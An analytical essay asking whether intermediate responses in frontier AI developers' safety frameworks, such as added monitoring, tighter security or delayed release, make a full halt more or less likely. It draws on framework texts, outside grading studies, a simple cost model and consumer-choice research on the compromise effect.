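# Whether graduated response options make frontier AI developers less likely to halt

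## Halts, thresholds and intermediate responses in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it looks for in its models and the safeguards it will apply when it finds them. The usual concerns are help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research faster than people can oversee it. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, when its models were still well short of these capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, other companies promised to publish frameworks too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six that had promised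 one but not published it.

Developers write these policies themselves, and for the most part nobody outside the company enforces them, though that is starting to change. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

A framework matters most when a new model is, or might be, dangerous and the safeguards are not ready. The developer could carry on unchanged, or it could halt, which means stopping all further training and deployment of that model until stated conditions are met. It could also choose from many intermediate responses, such as tightening security or delaying release. Having these options may make a halt less likely, but there are plausible arguments both ways.

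### From a test result to a threshold declaration

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has promised a stronger response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a "novice" (anyone with basic relevant training) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production cycle with no human involved.

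Developers can't directly test whether a model would help novices build a weapon, because that would mean letting novices try, so they rely on proxies. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance, for each one, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. The biology questions cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Staff run the tests at the model's highest settings, on a version that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the results are unclear, a slower "deep dive" can follow, with outside evaluators or studies in a real laboratory.

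The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. It weighs all the evidence, so a high test score alone does not determine its finding. The panel only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

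Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. They had to do a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements in technique had accumulated. If they could not show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, Anthropic would treat it as having crossed and move up to the next of its numbered AI Safety Levels. This was usually ASL-3, which comprises one standard for protecting the model against misuse and another for protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether staff had made their case. If the two decided to deploy the model, they had to share that decision with the board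 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, before going ahead.

Either process can end in a threshold declaration, in which the developer states that a model has crossed a threshold or that it cannot rule this out. A response is precautionary when the developer applies a threshold's safeguards without having established that the model crossed it. Anthropic warned that a model might remain in this uncertain state for "a substantial period".

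At both companies, the person who makes the final decision on the finding also runs the business that will bear the consequences. This seems to be the norm. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in all twelve frameworks and found the role described in detail only in Anthropic's.

### The responses, in order of cost

A framework's menu is the set of responses it makes available after a declaration. The table lists responses roughly from least to most burdensome.

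| Response | What the developer does | Example of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Added monitoring | Watches more closely for dangerous requests or behaviour | "increasing the sensitivity of automated monitoring" (Anthropic) |
| Tighter security | Makes the model's weights harder to steal | "Require security controls meeting High standard" (OpenAI) |
| Restricted access | Keeps the riskiest abilities for vetted users | "limit access to higher capabilities to trusted actors" (OpenAI) |
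| Delayed release | Holds the model back until safeguards are ready | "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" (OpenAI) |
| Limits on internal use | Restricts what its own staff and systems do with the model | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" (OpenAI) |
| Partial pause | Stops some activities while others go on | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (Anthropic) |
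| Halt | Stops all training and deployment of the model | "halt further development" (OpenAI) |

The order is only approximate, and the responses in the upper rows can still be expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of the company's newest monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored work. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5–10% of its employees. A short delay to a minor release could easily cost less than either. Still, a developer can usually add monitoring and security while continuing to sell the model and train the next one. The responses in the lower rows take away revenue or research time, and a halt takes away both.

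The line between a partial pause and a halt can also be hard to draw. Anthropic's sentence in the table concerns a new model, still in training, that has caught up with an earlier one whose security is not yet good enough. Training of the new model stops, but the earlier model can stay in use under temporary protections, so this counts as a partial pause.

### What four developers wrote about stopping

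At High, OpenAI promises to hold back deployment but does not mention stopping development, so training can continue throughout. In all three areas the guideline is to "Require security controls meeting High standard". For biology and chemistry, the company also requires safeguards against misuse "before external deployment". For cybersecurity, it requires those too, as well as safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its makers' intentions) before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

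At the Critical level, OpenAI's guideline is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", with almost the same wording in all three areas. This is the plainest promise to stop in the four frameworks discussed here, but OpenAI can end the halt under this clause just by specifying the safeguards. Elsewhere in the document, it undertakes to have sufficient safeguards in place while it develops any Critical model. If OpenAI specifies the safeguards before a model reaches Critical, the clause never requires a halt. OpenAI had no Critical model when it published this text in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model, Astra, in September 2026.

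OpenAI's Critical guideline also doesn't include a partial pause, so on paper the company goes straight from the High safeguards to a halt. But when safeguards on a deployment fall short, OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group to strive for further actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which suggests that the company would look for something milder than a halt if it could.

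The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have stayed in force well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, in a separate document on its compliance with Californian and European rules. In August it announced that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included many more options between continuing and stopping. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place at once, the company would first use interim measures, which had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard but be faster or simpler to set up. It might block certain answers, substitute a weaker model in one subject area, or move the weights to an isolated network. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed the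 customer's experience least.

If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights, which goes further than a halt because there is nothing left to resume. Anthropic wrote that, given the interim options, "stronger restrictions should rarely be necessary". It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable as the one awaiting better security. A promise to halt if the required safeguards are not in place is called a pause commitment. Anthropic's depended only on security, so once the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place, training could continue even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

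That text is no longer current. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, though it says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had reached version 3.3 by the end of May.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the third version of its safety framework in September 2025. The company extended it to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, adding Tracked Capability Levels in certain areas. Stelling and colleagues found almost nothing about stopping in version 3.0. The company sets out security levels and other mitigations that it adapts to the case. Some of these are closer to advice than obligation. For one threshold, it writes that substantially stronger security is "recommended".

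Amazon's safety framework covers security in much more detail than halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave its nearly three-page description of how it protects model weights 74%, the highest score of the twelve companies. They gave its policy on pausing development 25%, their score for a partial treatment with few details. If a model exceeds what Amazon calls a Critical Capability Threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.

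Several developers also allow themselves to reduce their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this provided that it discloses the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in similar circumstances, and would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0. Because a commitment to pause depends on which safeguards are required, these clauses can remove the grounds for a halt even if the commitment itself is unchanged.

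### How outside graders scored the promises to stop

The most systematic comparison of these texts is the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, using a seven-point scale from 0% to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked the results for consistency. The graders looked only at the frameworks and marked down phrases like "may consider". Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42.

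One of the 65 criteria covers putting development on hold. For full marks, a company must commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot show that its safeguards meet the required level. It must also describe how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on their promises to stop, at 50%. Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 25%, Google DeepMind and Naver 10%, and Cohere 0%. The median was 25%, compared with 18% across all criteria, so these promises are weak but not the weakest part of the frameworks.

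The four companies received top marks for quite different reasons. OpenAI commits to halting development but does not address withdrawing a released model. Anthropic covered both, but used softer language about deployment than about training. Meta promises to stop development if its mitigations fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a similar model from another developer could release Meta from the promise. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

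Oddly, this last sentence scored as high as OpenAI's flat instruction to halt, even though the graders say they dislike discretionary language. The scale has no step between 25% and 50%, which probably explains some of this. The scores seem to be a reasonable guide to which companies have written something substantial about stopping, but not to which of them would stop. The graders caution that a published commitment may not match practice, and point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card reporting its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share them. Anthropic's 50% is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced.

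### Two views of the menu

On the off-ramp view, intermediate responses replace halts that would otherwise have happened. A developer that can respond to a dangerous finding by adding monitoring or delaying a release will generally do so instead of halting.

On the honest-declaration view, a developer is more likely to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when it can respond with something less disruptive than a halt. If a halt were the only consequence, the developer would have a strong reason to conclude that its model fell just short of the threshold, and then no safeguards would follow.

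## What it means for a menu of responses to make a halt less likely

Testing either view means comparing two situations in which the same developer has trained the same model and the model has crossed the same capability threshold. In the first, a halt is the only response the developer's framework allows once the threshold is declared crossed. In the second, the framework also allows intermediate responses. The fuller menu makes a halt less likely if the developer would halt less often in the second situation than in the first.

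Nobody can observe both situations, and the obvious substitute comparisons are unreliable. Companies with long menus may differ from companies with short ones in other ways, such as how worried their leaders are. Comparing a company before and after it revises its framework is also difficult, because revisions tend to change several things at once. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it also redefined its threshold for automated AI research and promised regular risk reports, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI. A halt-only framework is also an idealisation, since Stelling and colleagues found no clear, binding promise to halt in most of the frameworks they graded.

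### The two chances that make up a halt

A developer halts under its framework only if it declares that a model crossed the threshold and then halts in response. The chance of a halt after a crossing is therefore *p* × *q*, where *p* is the chance that the developer declares the crossing and *q* is the chance that it then halts. For example, a developer that declares half of its crossings and halts after 40% of those declarations halts after 20% of its crossings. This calculation excludes any halts for reasons outside the framework, such as a security breach.

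Intermediate responses lower *q* on the off-ramp view and raise *p* on the honest-declaration view. Both could easily be true, and then the effect on halts depends on which chance changes more. Outsiders can estimate *q* by checking how many declarations led to a halt, but they can't estimate *p* because they don't know how many crossings went undeclared.

The two chances also affect each other. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, analysed courts that convict only when they have no reasonable doubt. In that setting a higher penalty lowers the chance of conviction, so imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime. A developer judging its own model has more reason than a court to find doubt, because it would bear the penalty itself. A framework that guarantees a halt after every declaration sets *q* at 100%, but it may lower *p*.

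### A model of one decision

A simple cost model shows when each effect occurs. Suppose that a developer knows its model has crossed a threshold and picks whichever response costs it least. Five numbers determine the choice:

- *H* is the harm that the developer itself counts if it carries on unchanged. This could include lawsuits, a damaged reputation, and its leaders' own concern about people getting hurt.
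- *D* is the expected penalty for not declaring. A one-in-ten chance of losing 300 gives a *D* of 30.
- *C* is the cost of a halt, including lost sales and lost ground to competitors.
- *m* is the cost of an intermediate response.
- *r* is the share of *H* that the intermediate response removes.

Carrying on without a declaration results in a loss of *H* + *D*. Declaring and halting results in a loss of *C*, assuming a halt removes all the harm. Declaring and choosing the intermediate response results in a loss of *m* + (1 − *r*)*H*, where *m* is the loss from the response itself and (1 − *r*)*H* is the remaining harm. The table sets *C* at 100, *m* at 20 and *D* at 30. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

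| Case | Silence | Intermediate response | Halt | Choice on a halt-only menu | Choice on the fuller menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 50, *r* = 0.7 | 80 | 35 | 100 | Silence | Intermediate response |
| *H* = 90, *r* = 0.7 | 120 | 47 | 100 | Halt | Intermediate response |
| *H* = 90, *r* = 0.1 | 120 | 101 | 100 | Halt | Halt |

When *H* is 50, a developer that would stay silent on the shorter menu makes a declaration and adopts some safeguards on the fuller one, as the honest-declaration view predicts. When *H* is 90, a developer that would halt on the shorter menu chooses a milder response on the fuller one, as the off-ramp view predicts. If the intermediate response removes only a tenth of the harm, the developer with *H* at 90 halts on either menu, though by a narrow margin.

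With these costs and an *r* of 0.7, the halt-only developer halts whenever *H* is above 70, while the developer with the fuller menu halts only when *H* is above about 267. Between those two values, the menu always prevents a halt that would otherwise have happened. Below 70, it always leads to a declaration that would otherwise not have been made. Which happens more often depends on how much harm developers count, and nobody outside the companies knows that.

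The real costs are hard to estimate too. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, wrote that declaring either of two higher thresholds under the old policy could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He thought that meeting the required standards might mean pausing for years, which suggests a very large *C*. But *m* isn't always small. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards in August 2026 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

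The developer's choice between silence and declaration resembles the one modeled in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991). In that model, a person who has caused harm reports it only if the charge for reporting is no more than the expected penalty for silence, so an authority can get everyone to report by setting the charge equal to that expected penalty. For the AI developer, the charge for declaring is the cost of a halt minus the harm that the halt avoids, or *C* − *H*. When *H* is 50, this charge is 50 and the expected penalty is only 30, so the developer stays silent.

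In the enforcement model, an authority sets both the charge and the penalty and examines people at a known rate, but an AI developer largely sets its own charge when it writes its framework.

### The danger of overestimating *r*

When *H* is 90, the developer prefers the intermediate response to a halt if it thinks *r* is above about 0.11. The developer gives up 80 less with the response than with a halt, so the response doesn't have to work very well.

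Suppose the developer believes *r* is 0.7 when it is really 0.1. It expects a total cost of 47 but incurs 101, because the remaining harm is 81 rather than 27. By the developer's own accounting, this mistake hardly matters, because a halt would have cost 100. The opposite mistake is much worse for the company. If it believes *r* is 0.1 when it is really 0.7, it halts at a cost of 100 when the alternative would have cost 47.

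In this example, a developer that considers only its own costs loses more by underrating its safeguards than by overrating them. Overrating them is worse for everyone else, because it triples the remaining harm, which may include harm to them that the developer never counted. At higher stakes, overrating the safeguards hurts the developer too. With an *H* of 200, it would expect a cost of 80 but incur 200, twice the cost of a halt.

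At present, the developer usually estimates *r* itself. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards on Astra, for instance. Williams and Freund similarly complain that Anthropic's new risk reports leave the company "grading its own homework" in most cases. A longer menu can make this worse, because a developer that estimates the value of six safeguards and picks the one that looks best will tend to pick one it has overrated.

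### Why an extra option can't produce more halts in a single decision

In the cost model, any developer that halts when given the fuller menu would also halt when given the halt-only menu. This follows from a general principle of choice called regularity, which Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) define in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*: adding an option to a set should never raise the chance that a person picks one already there. *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026), a paper on retail choice, notes that researchers commonly regard regularity as the weakest form of rational choice.

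Suppose a developer's valuations vary from one occasion to the next, but it always picks the option it values most at the time. It halts on the fuller menu only when it values halting more than both silence and the intermediate response. On any such occasion, it would also have halted on the shorter menu, where silence is the only alternative.

For the same reason, silence can't become more likely either. In a single decision, then, the fuller menu can't make a declaration less likely or a halt more likely. The honest-declaration view is right about declarations, and the off-ramp view is right about halts.

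All this assumes stable preferences, meaning the new option doesn't change how much the developer values the old ones. People in experiments sometimes violate regularity, but Rieskamp and colleagues expect it to hold in most cases without an obviously deficient option.

Companies are groups, and how a group combines its members' choices can affect whether a new option makes a halt more likely. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example of two imaginary people whose average chance of choosing one option rises from 45% to 55% when they get a third option. Averaging doesn't cause this increase, because each person's own chance also rises by ten percentage points. But voting can make a halt win even when nobody switches to it. If nine executives prefer silence to a halt by five votes to four, and three of the five switch to a new intermediate response, a halt wins with four votes to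 three for the intermediate response and two for silence. At OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive has a decisive role in the finding, so vote-splitting is probably not a major concern.

Honest declarations can therefore lead to more halts only over several decisions. The developer with an *H* of 50, for example, declares and adds monitoring because its menu allows this. If the monitoring then reveals that *H* is really 90 and *r* only 0.1, the developer halts, because halting means a loss of 100 and the alternative a loss of 101. Regularity still holds, because the developer makes its later decision with new information. On a halt-only menu, it would have stayed silent at the start and might never have learned how dangerous the model was.

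### How many declarations have to lead to a halt

Suppose that for every 100 crossings, a halt-only menu yields 20 declarations, all of which end in a halt, and a fuller menu yields 80 declarations. The fuller menu produces more halts only if more than 20 of those 80 declarations (25%) eventually lead to one.

Halts become more common only if the share of declarations that lead to a halt exceeds the old number of halts divided by the new number of declarations. If the fuller menu yields only 40 declarations, more than half must lead to a halt. If it yields 25, more than 80% must. A small gain in honesty therefore increases halts only if almost every declaration still ends in one.

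The 25% may be harder to reach than it looks. The 60 extra declarations come from cases in which the developer would rather have stayed silent than halted, so it probably wasn't very worried about those models. If half of the original 20 cases still lead straight to a halt, then more than 10 of the other 70, or about one in seven, must lead to a halt later, even though 60 of those 70 are the extra cases.

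However, the assumption of 20 halts under the halt-only menu may be far too high. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Williams and Freund had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to do so. If only two of the 20 declarations would have ended in a halt, the fuller menu would match that with halts in just 2.5% of its 80 declarations. If none would have, there would be no halts for intermediate responses to replace.

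### Fewer halts can mean less harm

Halts are meant to prevent harm, so having fewer of them isn't necessarily bad. Suppose 80 of 100 crossings have an *H* of 50 and the other 20 have an *H* of 90, with the same costs as before. On the halt-only menu, the developer stays silent in the first 80 cases and halts in the other 20, so the total harm is 80 × 50, or 4,000. On the fuller menu, it never halts but removes 70% of the harm in every case, so the total is 80 × 15 plus 20 × 27, or 1,740, which is less than half as much.

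This result depends heavily on *r*. If the developer believes *r* is 0.7 when it is really 0.1, the developer makes the same choices, but total harm is 5,220, which is more than under the halt-only menu. With these numbers, the fuller menu reduces harm only if the true *r* is above about 0.31.

Which menu leaves less harm also depends on whether the developer counts all the harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms that lose their future profits in a disaster but bear none of society's other losses. Real developers may be in a similar position, especially in the worst cases, since a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the harm to everyone in the 20 worst cases is ten times what the developer counts. The halt-only menu still leaves harm of 4,000, because the developer halts in all 20. The fuller menu now leaves 6,600, even if *r*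 is 0.7.

The assumption that a halt removes all harm is also too generous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has moved ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. A real developer that has halted still has the model's weights, which someone could steal. But outsiders can often see whether a company has halted, whereas *H* and *r* are mostly guesswork, so halts are worth counting alongside any estimate of harm.

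### What the model leaves out

How much a firm loses by halting depends on what its competitors do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can choose any speed of development from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or hold back, and each choice makes sense if the other firm does the same. When the risk is high, only holding back is stable. Firms that are level with each other and with safety research then advance at the pace of that research, which is a kind of permanent intermediate response and carries no risk in this model.

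Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A menu that encourages declarations might help by showing rivals where a developer stands, and so might reduce what the developer would lose by halting later. Karnofsky is much less hopeful about restraint between companies. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

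In the model, the developer knows when it has crossed the threshold, but real developers often don't. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further tests would show they had crossed a threshold. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 on this basis. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

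The menu matters more when the developer is unsure whether the model has crossed. Suppose *H* is 90, *r* is 0.7, and the developer faces the harm and the penalty only if the model really has crossed. The developer declares a crossing once it is about 22% sure with the fuller menu, but only if it is at least 83% sure with the halt-only menu. The fuller menu therefore lets it respond as a precaution, and it loses 20 instead of 100 if the alarm is false. A developer that is between 22% and 83% sure would have declared nothing under the halt-only menu, so the fuller menu doesn't replace a halt in that range.

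A developer with a halt-only framework could add monitoring without declaring that it has crossed a threshold. When *H* is 50, this costs 35 plus the expected penalty of 30, or 65, which is less than the 80 for doing nothing. When *H* is 90, it costs 77, which is less than a halt. If developers behave this way, the fuller menu replaces fewer halts and prevents less harm than the simple model implies, and its main effect is to let outsiders learn about the crossing.

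A developer can also rewrite its own framework. When *H* is 90, a developer with a halt-only menu would rather drop its promise and carry on than halt, if dropping the promise loses it less than 10 in trust and removes the penalty for silence. Anthropic has already dropped such a promise, and OpenAI's rewrite followed its finding that Astra might have reached a critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

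## The argument that intermediate responses draw decisions away from stopping

In the cost model, an intermediate response replaces a halt only when the developer expects to lose less by it. Some critics of AI companies suspect something worse, which is that a moderate response attracts people more than it deserves to and then makes it harder for them to go further. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

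1. People choosing among options that run from mild to severe favour the middle.
2. An intermediate response satisfies the feeling that the developer ought to do something, so the pressure to stop fades.
3. Each step becomes the new normal, and what the developer has spent on it makes stopping harder.
4. The developer judges for itself whether the step was enough.

Nobody seems to have combined all four parts into one argument about AI developers, so this version is a reconstruction. Critics have argued for individual parts, mostly when discussing Anthropic.

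### What critics wrote about Anthropic's policy

The most detailed criticism followed Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi worried that without "the forcing function of having to stop", the company would invest too little in precautions. A forcing function here is a consequence unpleasant enough that people prepare to avoid it. Anthropic had replaced the commitments with a list of public goals, and thezvi doubted that the embarrassment of missing one would push the company as hard.

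Chris Painter, the director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, liked the new policy's emphasis on transparent risk reporting, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*. But he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger might grow slowly without ever setting off an alarm. Under the old policy, a model reaching a threshold could set off that alarm.

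Neither critic objected to intermediate responses themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger", but version 2.2 already had many milder measures. In 2026 the company removed the most severe measure, a promised halt. The critics are therefore complaining that milder responses work less well without a halt to back them up, which is not quite the same as saying that milder responses displace halts.

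The 2023 debate over Anthropic's first policy came closer to the off-ramp view. thezvi recalls that many people who feared AI saw such policies as a compromise between racing and pausing. A company could carry on for now because it had promised to stop later if its safeguards fell behind. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear. He quoted the policy's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's safeguards lagged. Read literally, the "and/or" already allowed Anthropic to delay deployment instead of pausing scaling.

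### Do people favour the middle?

People tend to choose an option more often when it is the middle one, which marketing researchers call the compromise effect. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) reports a study in which 372 students chose among products such as calculators, where models with more functions were more likely to need repair. Each student saw only some of the range, so the same calculator was the middle option for some students and an extreme one for others. Students chose the 16-function model 48% of the time when it was the middle option and 26% of the time when it was the simplest of three. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option.

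Simonson and Tversky followed with 22 experiments in *Choice in Context* (1992), each with 100 to 220 people, mostly business and psychology students. In the best-known experiment, people split evenly between a basic camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When the researchers added a $470 model, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the basic one.

The camera experiment added an extreme option to two milder ones. The parallel in AI, if there is one, is adding a halt clause to a framework, which would move a developer from doing nothing to doing something moderate. The off-ramp view concerns the opposite change, adding a middle option to two extremes. Simonson and Tversky tested that too, with groups of about 40 to 60 people.

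| Product | Cheapest and dearest only | After adding a middle option |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 51% cheapest, 49% dearest | 9% cheapest, 48% middle, 43% dearest |
| Dental insurance, middle plan at $165 | 57% cheapest, 43% dearest | 28% cheapest, 25% middle, 47% dearest |
| Dental insurance, middle plan at $195 | 57% cheapest, 43% dearest | 33% cheapest, 12% middle, 55% dearest |
| Binoculars, middle pair at $28 | 45% cheapest, 55% dearest | 12% cheapest, 53% middle, 35% dearest |
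| Binoculars, middle pair at $36 | 45% cheapest, 55% dearest | 5% cheapest, 24% middle, 71% dearest |

The middle option took most of its share from the cheapest one. The most expensive option lost share in only two of these five comparisons and gained share in the other three, which violates regularity. If a halt is like the most expensive option, which offers the most protection, these results favour the honest-declaration view, because most of the people who chose the middle option would otherwise have chosen the least protective one.

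The two middle pairs of binoculars had the same magnification, but one cost $28 and the other $36. Adding the $28 pair cut the most expensive option's share by 20 percentage points, while adding the $36 pair raised it by 16. An intermediate response is probably most likely to replace a halt when it seems to achieve a lot for what the developer gives up.

The effect of an intermediate option also depends on what the chooser cares about. Simonson and Tversky suggest that buyers treat quality as the goal and price as a means, which makes the lowest quality in a set of three look worse to them than the highest price. They found the same shift towards the more important attribute in choices between CD players and between bets. An intermediate response might therefore draw a developer away from inaction if its main goal was safety, but away from a halt if it mainly wanted to stay at the frontier.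 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said of the 2026 change that the company felt stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", so it may not have seen a halt as the high-quality option.

Later work confirms the compromise effect but suggests that it is weaker in the situation the off-ramp view describes. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) pooled 142 experimental observations and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others, though the size of the effect varied greatly with the experiment's design. The effect was less likely to appear when researchers compared a set of two options with a set of three, which is the comparison that matters here, and when the trade-off was between price and quality. It was more likely when options differed in more respects or in non-numerical ways, and both are true of a decision about a dangerous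 model.

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, distinguishes two measures of whether people favour the middle option. Among people who chose either the middle option or a given rival, the share choosing the middle reliably rose, but the middle option's share of all choices rose only weakly. For the off-ramp view, the relevant figure is the share of all decisions that end in a halt, which neither measure gives directly.

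The argument can hold without this premise, because intermediate responses replace some halts in the cost model even when developers are unbiased. The compromise effect would only lead developers to choose the middle option more often than its costs and benefits justify.

### High stakes, expertise and committees

Choosing a calculator in a classroom differs greatly from deciding whether to stop training a frontier model. In *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Lang (2026) reviewed 460 tests of the compromise effect and 14 related ones, and found that too few attached economic consequences to people's choices. Real consequences seem to weaken people's preference for the middle option. In *Fact or Artifact*, Müller, Kroll and Vogt made participants' choices in the laboratory binding. Lang lists two studies by Müller and colleagues in which the compromise effect was smaller when choices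 had consequences, and one by another researcher that found no clear difference.

*How durable are compromise effects?* (Vogt and colleagues, 2016) reports that the compromise effect persisted for durable goods even when people paid for real branded products and were free to buy nothing. Its comparison with earlier studies suggests that people who think harder about a choice are drawn more to the middle. In a second experiment, the effect shrank when low serotonin impaired participants' thinking. So careful deliberation inside a company wouldn't necessarily protect it from the effect. *Controlling for the Compromise Effect Debiases Estimates of Risk Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) shows that the effect also distorts economists' measurements of how much risk people will accept.

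The evidence on expertise is thinner. Lang cites one study in which the compromise effect was weaker among people who knew the product well. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), an early version of the 2016 meta-analysis, compared 83 cases from 13 studies and found no significant difference between undergraduates and other participants. Perhaps what weakens the effect is familiarity with the particular choice rather than general sophistication. If so, AI executives may be susceptible to it, because hardly any of them have halted a frontier model.

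According to Lang, the effect is also weaker when people can put off the decision. When they can decline to buy anything, some who would have settled for the middle option choose nothing instead. A developer can nearly always put off the decision by ordering more tests or finding that its model fell short of the threshold. In such cases, inaction draws decisions away from the intermediate response.

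The way groups make decisions also counts against a pull to the middle. Furnham argues in *Group polarisation and risky decisions* that groups usually reach more extreme decisions than their members would separately, and often riskier ones. For a company with a dangerous model, the risky extreme is to carry on, so this tendency doesn't make a halt any more likely. Group polarisation may not matter much where the chief executive has the final say.

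The number of options could matter too. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people picked objectively more extreme options from larger sets. A larger set often has several options near each end, so none of them stands out as extreme. A framework that listed three or four kinds of partial pause beside a full halt might make the halt look less drastic. Most of the options in current frameworks are near the mild end, which would tend to make mild responses look ordinary.

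### Whether a half-measure relieves the pressure to stop

After a worrying test result, a developer's staff, board and critics may want it to act. If it tightens security, some of them may feel that it has done so. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in individuals, called moral licensing, in which people who have just done something good feel freer to do something worse. The experiments on moral licensing have had mixed results in replication and mostly concern small personal choices, so they lend little support to a claim about companies.

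Simonson's experiments are more relevant, because he tested whether people favor the middle option more when they expect others to judge them. Someone who doesn't know what the judges want can treat the middle option as the safest. A chief executive who answers to both investors and worried safety researchers is in a similar position. In Simonson's pilot study of 147 students, those told that they might have to defend their choices in class showed a stronger compromise effect than those promised confidentiality. In the main study of 372 students, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

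The larger study may have been a weak test, because students in the public condition rated their chance of having to justify themselves at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 for the others. An executive facing a board has much more reason to expect questions. Still, a pilot result that the main study failed to confirm gives the premise little support.

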